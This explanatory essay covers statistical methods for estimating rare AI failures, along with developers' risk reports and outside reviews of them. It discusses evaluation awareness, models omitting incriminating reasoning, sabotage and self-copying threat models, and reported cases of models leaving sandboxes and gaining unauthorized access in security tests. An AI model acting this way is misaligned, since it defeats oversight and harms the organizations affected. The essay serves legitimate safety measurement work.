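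In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. Among tasks where neither model voiced suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so voiced suspicion doesn't account for the difference.

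Unvoiced suspicion, however, might explain the apparent improvement. Some of the improvement could also come from misbehavior that the monitor missed. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information.

Even so, replayed tasks seem to arouse much less suspicion than artificial ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

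### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so without a substitute they would have to take OpenAI's averages on trust. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could be that substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

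In the main study, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to the real rate, although the people in those conversations had been using much older models.

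WildChat is less informative about work with tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as misreporting tool results. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error for all eight misalignment categories, a factor of only 3.6, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

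Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty lost the most accuracy, since it is hard to tell that a model was unsure without seeing its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke dangerous behavior such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models, which is surprising because one tests everyday chat and the other tests high-stakes misconduct. Perhaps models that behave well in everyday chat also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll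 suggest a more cautious explanation. Common, minor faults may largely determine Petri's overall score too, in which case it mainly measures average behavior rather than the tail.

### What the average leaves out

An average describes only the traffic that was sampled. Besides business customers, attached files and outside developers' programs, the main study left out Codex, temporary chats, and everyone who had declined to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose those privacy settings when they want to discuss something sensitive. Suppose a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses in the sampled traffic and 100 times per 100,000 in the rest. If the rest makes up 30% of all responses, the true average is 37 per 100,000, nearly four times the published rate of 10.

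Traffic missing from a measurement can have a very different rate of misbehavior, as coding shows. In the replay of employees' tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged minor misbehavior in 13.6% of tasks with Astra and 19.5% with Sol, while the most common fault in GPT-5.4's chat traffic occurred in 0.3% of responses. The definitions differ, and a coding task gives a model many more chances to do something wrong, but the chat figure is still a poor estimate of the coding one.

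The mean also counts every failure equally. Adding up the 20 rates for GPT-5.4 gives about 1,444 failures per 100,000 responses, and four kinds of dishonesty account for 72% of them. Sexual content involving minors accounts for less than 1%, so halving it would barely change the total. OpenAI avoids this problem by reporting the categories separately, and it grades its coding agents' failures by severity. But even within a category, a rate doesn't show how much harm was done. The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health tests check whether a response broke a policy rather than whether it helped or harmed the user. The same objection applies to rates from real traffic, because those graders also look for violations.

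A good average can hide a group of users who fare badly. Suppose 2% of a model's traffic comes from teenagers, and 500 of every 100,000 responses they get are harmful, compared with 10 of every 100,000 for everyone else. The average is 19.8 per 100,000. If an update halves the rate for everyone else but raises it to 600 for teenagers, the average falls to 16.9, and the developer reports an improvement. OpenAI now has separate tests for users under 18, but they consist of difficult cases, and OpenAI warns against treating the results as estimates of how often failures happen in typical use.

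The choice of test settings can also hide a group of users. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs its safety tests with the models' lowest reasoning settings because these cover the vast majority of use. That makes sense for measuring an average, but it reveals little about the minority who use higher settings.

Sampling by message also hides how bad responses are spread across users. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence in about 32 of every 100,000 responses. The harm is small if thousands of people each received one of these responses, but could be serious if a few lonely people received them every night. The rate is the same in both cases, and the grader judges only one reply at a time. Calculating a rate for each user and then looking at the 1% of users with the highest rates would reveal the difference.

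Usage also changes while a model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the model's instructions. Williams and colleagues recommend sampling the most recent conversations, but they don't consider their results evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

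Developers can't use recent data to predict how often a model will fail once people deliberately exploit a weakness. The invented Model B, which fails half the time in rare crafted contexts, averages 1.5 failures per 100,000 responses. If somebody publishes the trick and those contexts become a thousand times more common, the average rises to about 501 per 100,000. For ordinary faults, a developer can measure again and retrain before much harm accumulates, as Christiano's low-stakes argument requires, but retraining comes too late if the trick helps somebody build a weapon.

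Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million responses a day, a fault just below that limit could occur nearly 500 times a day. That rate would be tolerable for calculator hacking, but not for an agent that wipes its users' files. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the dangerous contexts and then correcting for the oversampling. They add that even this would fail if a new model's abilities created dangers that the old conversations don't bring out.

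## Statistical estimates of failures too rare to observe

A developer who tests a model n times and sees no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound. After a million clean tests, the true rate could be as high as three in a million, which would mean 300 failures a day on a service that produces 100 million responses daily.

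This bound is far too loose for irreversible catastrophes. The hypothetical Model C commits its irreversible act in one context in 10 million, so a test of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

Even failures that do show up in testing take many tests to measure precisely. Estimating an error rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 1% of that rate takes about 100 million random tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reaches roughly that precision with far fewer tests by learning which inputs a model tends to get wrong, testing mostly those, and correcting for the oversampling. The method relies on the failures having a pattern and on the search finding some of them. When a test set contains no failures, researchers need another source of information.

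### Extrapolating from near misses

A query with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful response and a query with a one in a billion chance will both usually pass a single test. Jones and colleagues therefore measure p(x) itself, and use the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst queries will be in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the distribution expected after release, and measure p(x) for each.
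2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

If S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ, the line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

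ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities, and any score on the line converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the line puts p(x) at 10⁻⁶ for the top one in 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the top one in 1,000. A straight line on this scale means the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it fell from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so the next exponents are 2.67 and 1.78. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

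Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the upper tail of the scores is straight on this plot. They support this choice partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve as developers train them with more computing power. This is a reason to try a straight line, but whether it works has to be checked against real results.

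SABER, the method for forecasting attack success, extrapolates to more attempts on the same requests, whereas this method extrapolates to requests that nobody has tried.

### Three forecasts for three threats

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, each of which suits a different threat:

| Quantity | Definition | Threat it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest p(x) among n queries | Misuse: the most effective jailbreak among n |
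| Behavior frequency | The share of queries with p(x) above a threshold, such as 0.5 | Ordinary failures: how many contexts regularly cause the behavior |
| Aggregate risk | The chance that at least one of n responses shows the behavior | Irreversible catastrophe: a single occurrence is enough |

The measures match the threats only approximately. Worst-query risk describes attackers who draw their queries from a fixed pool, so it leaves out attackers who learn from each failed attempt. Behavior frequency misses faults that are rare in every context. The hypothetical Model A misbehaves in one response in 1,000 in every context, so its behavior frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, although it produces far more failures than the other two models.

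If uses are independent, aggregate risk depends only on the traffic-weighted mean, but a small test may miss the dangerous contexts that contribute most of that mean. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small risks add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For misuse, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries designed to get the answer. In most of the experiments, p(x) was the probability that the target model would write one particular sentence containing the answer. Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate this exactly, without sampling. The target models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the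 base versions of both.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model of −log p). The bell curve gives too much weight to the majority of queries, which provide little information about the worst ones. The difference was even larger for behavior frequency, where the average error was a factor of about six for the tail method and several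 thousand for the bell curve.

One fixed sentence is a narrow definition of a harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each query and looked for a key word anywhere in the text. In some cases, no query in the small test had more than a 0.5 probability of producing the key word, but a query in the larger set did. The method gave warning in 75% of these cases.

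The experiments on misaligned actions had no attacker. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. p(x) was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer.

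The tail method's forecast of the highest p(x) was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Forecasts matter most when no prompt in the small test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for the tail method and 0.18 for the bell curve. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined answers to ten questions. In forecasting the share of prompts that would lead the model to give a misaligned answer, the tail method was off by a factor of about 11 on average, and the bell curve by a factor of more than 10,000. This is promising evidence that tail forecasts can work without an attacker, but Jones and colleagues caution that a model may act differently in open-ended tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

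### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Calculating p(x) exactly is impossible when thousands of differently worded responses would count as harmful, so Angell and colleagues estimate it with *importance sampling*. They sample responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which misbehaves often, and weight each one to correct for how much less likely the original model is to write it.

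Suppose there are two possible harmful responses to a request. The researchers draw 1,000 responses from the unsafe version:

| Harmful response | Chance from original model | Chance from unsafe version | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 0.00025 | 400 | 0.1 |
| Instructions after a warning | 3 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.0015 | 200 | 0.3 |

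The weight is the chance from the original model divided by the chance from the unsafe version. The total weight of 0.4, divided by 1,000 responses, gives an estimate of 4 in 10,000, which is correct. Had the researchers drawn 1,000 responses from the original model, they would have had a 67% chance of seeing no harmful response at all. In general, for k responses o₁ to oₖ from the unsafe version,

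p(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ B(oᵢ) · P(oᵢ) / U(oᵢ)

where P is the probability under the original model, U is the probability under the unsafe version, and B is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

The unsafe version must misbehave in the same ways as the original. Otherwise, a single estimate can be badly wrong, even though the method is right on average. Suppose the original also writes a third harmful response 6 times in 10,000, and the unsafe version writes it only once in 10,000. The true probability is now 10 in 10,000. The third response has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 responses from the unsafe version, in which case the estimate stays at about 4 in 10,000. If it appears once, its weight of 6 raises the estimate to about 64 in 10,000.

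Angell and colleagues build the unsafe version with *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They compare the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction in that activity associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

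They checked the results by drawing 10,000 responses to each request from the original model. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, tested with 20 leading but harmless questions each. It reduced the number of responses needed most where misbehavior was rarest.

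The 10,000-response check also showed that the number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew only a few samples per request, but Qwen looked safer after 1,000. After 10,000 samples, Qwen had answered 64% of the requests harmfully at least once, compared with 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered 16.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once and 99.5% at least once in 10,000 samples.

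The estimates also helped find more dangerous wordings. On 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response within 100 samples to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimated risk. The researchers sampled these responses from the original model, which makes the result useful confirmation.

Some estimates are much harder to confirm. The method estimated Phi-4's chance of responding harmfully to one request at about five in a trillion. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful response, the 3/n bound shows only that the chance is probably below 3 in 10,000. The much smaller estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the unsafe version covers every likely way for the original to fail.

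Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers seem to have split the set by individual wording, in which case most of the original requests had rewordings in both groups. Their formula also gives zero probability to any risk higher than the highest in the first group, because they used the observed distribution without fitting a tail to it.

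### Estimating tails without the weights

Activation steering requires access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), which the leading commercial developers keep private. RARETRAP, a method by Eshra and colleagues, needs only prompts and responses. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones.

They used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, writes more than 20,000 tokens in response to prompts generated from random numbers. Of the first 1,000 responses, the longest tenth exceeded 878 tokens. The method then made random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, keeping a change only if the new response also exceeded 878 tokens. This produced a second set of 1,000, of which the longest tenth exceeded 1,719 tokens. In the third set, the longest tenth exceeded 8,118. In the fourth, about a third exceeded 20,000. The estimate is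 the product of these shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

That is about one in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 responses, and the same number of random samples would have included only one or two that long. In four comparisons on open models, the average of five RARETRAP estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from random sampling. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check this way.

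The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In nearly every response that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen no text. For some open models, generating the prompts with a different method changed the estimate by up to a factor of 100.

The method needs a severity score that rises gradually. Response length works this way, since a response of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, but it is hard to define what counts as a tenth of the way to disabling a company's monitoring. If a model switches from normal work to sabotage with nothing in between, the method has no intermediate events to use.

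### When real traffic contains something new

Jones and colleagues split one large set of similar queries into test queries and deployment queries, so both came from the same distribution, but real traffic is more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasting method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven open models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others, even though that was only about eight times as many prompts. The method mostly avoided underestimates in the 2025 study, but these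 results suggest it may not do so with real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Random noise tends to make the forecasts too high. If the tail bends away from the straight line, they can be too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, the forecasts will be too low. No forecaster can correct this if common prompts carry little information about rare ones.

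They propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In a game where prompts are meant to extract a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But without safeguards, the training improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, and the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks changes that would directly raise a risk score. A developer who trained a model this way would still need separate tests, because the model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

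### Too few points

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the slope of a line fitted to ten points will typically be off by at least a third. In the earlier example, where the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was 1.7%, changing the slope by a third in either direction gives a range of about 0.5% to 4.4%. The range widens with longer extrapolations.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily a small sample can mislead estimates of a tail's shape. Zhou scored the toxicity of a model's responses with and without random noise added to its inputs, then compared the shapes of the two tails. With 2,000 prompts in each condition, the tail seemed much heavier with the noise. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 30 times smaller and practically zero. The small samples had nevertheless passed a standard test of whether the curve fitted the data.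 Zhou calculates that reliably detecting even a moderate difference in shape takes about 1,600 responses in the tail, or more than 30,000 prompts if the tail is the worst 5%.

The analyst's choices can also create an apparent effect. Zhou compared two models and found a difference in tail shape at only one of five possible cutoffs for where the tail begins. An analyst who reported only that cutoff would have had a publishable result. The shape of a tail is harder to estimate than the height of its next point, so these sample sizes don't apply directly to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. But anyone using such forecasts should check whether they change much with a different sample or a different number of points.

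### Which errors to tolerate

Estimation methods differ in both the size and the direction of their errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's most probable next token, which happened for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu developed a third method with less bias.

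The best method depended on how bad each kind of error was. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, the new method usually did best. When underestimates were much worse, the method that tended to overestimate could do best. Parulekar and Liu conclude that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer estimates that are too high, while someone worried about false alarms may prefer the less biased method. The choice of estimator, like the choice of measure, should therefore match the threat. For example, a developer has reason to accept some false alarms when deciding whether a model could disable its own oversight, but wants an accurate number when forecasting a minor fault.

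### Graders and independence

Small grading mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000, a test of a million responses will produce about ten false alarms. If the real failure occurs once in 10 million responses, the same test has about a 10% chance of containing one. People can check ten alarms by hand, but they can't check the other 999,990 responses for failures that the judge missed.

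Importance sampling can greatly magnify the effect of a false alarm on the estimate. Suppose the unsafe version writes a refusal that the original model is nine times as likely to write. If the judge wrongly labels this refusal as harmful once in 1,000 samples, that error adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate, more than 20 times the true figure of 4 in 10,000 in the two-response example. Harmful responses that the judge misses may be harder to detect than false alarms. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that the judge doesn't recognize.

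A judge's scoring scale can also distort the tail. Zhou used a toxicity classifier whose scores can't exceed 1. It gave nearly the same score, just below 1, to a violent threat in a story and to a football fan's swearing. Because so many scores were close to 1, the fitted tails had badly wrong shapes. Spreading out the scores near the limit fixed this statistical problem, but it can't make the classifier good at telling which response is more dangerous.

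The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a million test conversations come from 10,000 users with 100 conversations each, and a failure depends entirely on something about the user, such as an unusual software setup. The sample then contains only 10,000 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from three in a million to three in 10,000. Similarly, drawing more responses to the same prompts makes the estimate of p(x) more precise for those prompts but adds no new contexts.

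### When the opportunity is real

These methods estimate p(x) in contexts that the tester can create or sample, so evaluation awareness limits them all. If a model would sabotage a real server but not a staged one, importance sampling on the staged server would give a precise estimate that doesn't apply to the real one. A line fitted to the ten highest test scores would likewise describe only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

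The methods are more useful if the model is unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose it has a one in 100,000 chance of attempting sabotage in a staged context because it can't rule out that the opportunity is real. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this, but importance sampling might detect it, provided the unsafe version of the model attempts the same kind of sabotage. If the model confidently recognizes every test, the methods may have nothing to detect.

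Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest p(x) after release, so that a developer could watch it rise and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Because this uses real contexts instead of test ones, it avoids much of the problem of changing traffic. It helps with harms that are preceded by some warning, but not with a model that misbehaves only when one particular opportunity arises.

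### Why none of these studies observed a catastrophe

The events in these studies include forbidden sentences, multiple-choice answers, flattery, offensive words, leaked passwords and responses that are too long. To check their estimates, researchers had to choose events common enough to count. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated deployments, at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, could themselves have served as test sets. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale against a complete count.

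Deliberately causing many severe failures to measure them may also be dangerous, even in a test, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. They used a password game partly because repeating the earlier experiments on hazardous materials would have required releasing potentially dangerous material. Such substitutes can test whether the statistical methods work, but the tail of password leaks may have a different shape from the tail of sabotage.

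A bad response leads to a catastrophe only if the model acts on systems that matter, the safeguards fail, and people can't repair the damage. Suppose a model tries to disable its oversight once in 10 million tasks, and one attempt in 100 leads to a catastrophe. The risk is then one in a billion per task. Sampling the model's responses may help estimate how often it would try. The chance that an attempt leads to a catastrophe depends on the model's permissions, the company's monitoring and how quickly people react. A tenfold error in that chance changes the estimated risk as much as a tenfold error in how often the model tries.

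## Risk reports and expert judgment on irreversible harm

No AI model has yet caused an irreversible catastrophe, so researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the rate. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the rate of car accidents because millions happen every year. The first irreversible catastrophe may be the only one that matters, and an estimate based on it would come too late to prevent it.

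Developers do have records of billions of harmless responses, but these are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if training gave the model a hidden goal, all the copies have it. A billion responses from one model can therefore amount to a single trial. Suppose a developer has trained 12 models and none had a hidden goal. Even if the developer were certain of this and the models were independent draws, the chance that the next one has a hidden goal could be as high as 22%, by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound. The next model will probably also be more capable than those 12, which makes them a weaker guide to it.

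Developers therefore have to argue that the risk is low, using indirect evidence. Some of them publish the argument as a *risk report*.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model. The section on misalignment concerns a model that uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might do safety research badly on purpose, plant flaws in code for future models to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

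The argument combines evidence about capability (what a model is able to do), propensity (what it tends to do) and safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also separates *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of contexts, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. In outline, its judgments are:

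| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Less certain | Low | Likely |

The risk from each kind is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, times the chance that the safeguards fail.

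Pervasive misalignment would raise p(x) in many contexts, so ordinary tests should catch it unless the model hides it. Context-dependent misalignment may affect only the extreme tail, where tests are much less informative. Anthropic's case there relies partly on models' limited capability, because a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and the models of July 2026 weren't good enough to do that.

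Most of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has seen no serious sabotage, which is good evidence that little occurred if the claim is true. If it is false, several other parts of the argument fail too. Suppose three lines of defense each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if all three depend on the model being unable to defeat oversight, and there is a 5% chance that it can, the chance that all three fail is at least 5%, which is fifty times as high.

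Some of the evidence for that claim comes from what models write while they reason. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's training had exposed this written reasoning to grading pressure. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts.

Anthropic's case for its safeguards rests partly on the expectation that a misaligned model would make many attempts, so that people would notice at least one and respond. If they have a 20% chance of noticing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, their chance of noticing at least one in ten is 89%. This reasoning works well for harm that builds up slowly but poorly for a single irreversible act, and Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards would probably stop irreversible threats. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its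 evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions than about plans that need long, reliable and undetected work.

Anthropic also lists ways the August assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

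### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave well.

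They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting much of its argument. Experts often do this, but it limits how much the review adds. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It was therefore a second opinion on the same evidence, and anything missing from that version could have misled both parties. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither, and METR says the publication process changed none of its conclusions.

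METR has previously judged the conclusions of risk reports separately from their arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the equivalent part of the August report, this time with extensive access to private data. METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

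Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR's honesty can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

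### When safety depends on what a model cannot do

Low capability can make a tail risk small even when nobody knows much about the model's propensities. Suppose the chance that a model would ever try to cause a catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If an attempt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the risk is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million. Both figures are tiny, so the uncertainty about propensity hardly matters. If a later model's attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success, the same uncertainty gives a range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20.

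A safety argument based on incapacity therefore becomes weaker with each more capable model, even if the models' behavior in tests stays the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate how quickly this might happen. They measure the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. On METR's largely software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. If causing a catastrophe required tasks ten times longer than today's models can manage, the margin would last about a year at that rate. But nobody knows the real margin, and a model might need skills that these tasks don't measure.

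By the time METR published its October review, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, both after the report's coverage date. A risk report on the July models can't by itself show that their successors are safe.

It is also becoming harder to establish what a model can't do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the mistakes it saw, the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgment is reasonable, but it means experts were estimating both the capability limit and the risk that depended on it.

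### What a stress test measures

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. It had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from outside systems. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

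A fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement on this test. As with difficult prompts, though, the rate in real use also depends on how often the same temptation arises in real tasks. If one task in 100,000 runs in a similarly weak sandbox, and the model behaves there as it did in the test, it will use outside resources in about 3 of every 10 million tasks. If one in 100 does, the figure is about 3 in 10,000.

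The 3.1% figure is also not the probability of a catastrophe. Using a stray password is usually far less serious than disabling a company's oversight, and a model that does the first may or may not do the second. Because the figure is an average, the model could still misbehave every time in a few scenarios. A low rate in moderately tempting situations also doesn't limit how high p(x) could be in a much more tempting one.

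The measured rate of serious incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. An earlier search had found three of the four in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests where the model might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000.

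A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, produced a far higher rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a security exercise in 9 of 43 runs (about one in five) and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that protect released models were off. These investigations used different models and tasks, but much of the gap comes from the share of transcripts that gave the model a chance to do harm.

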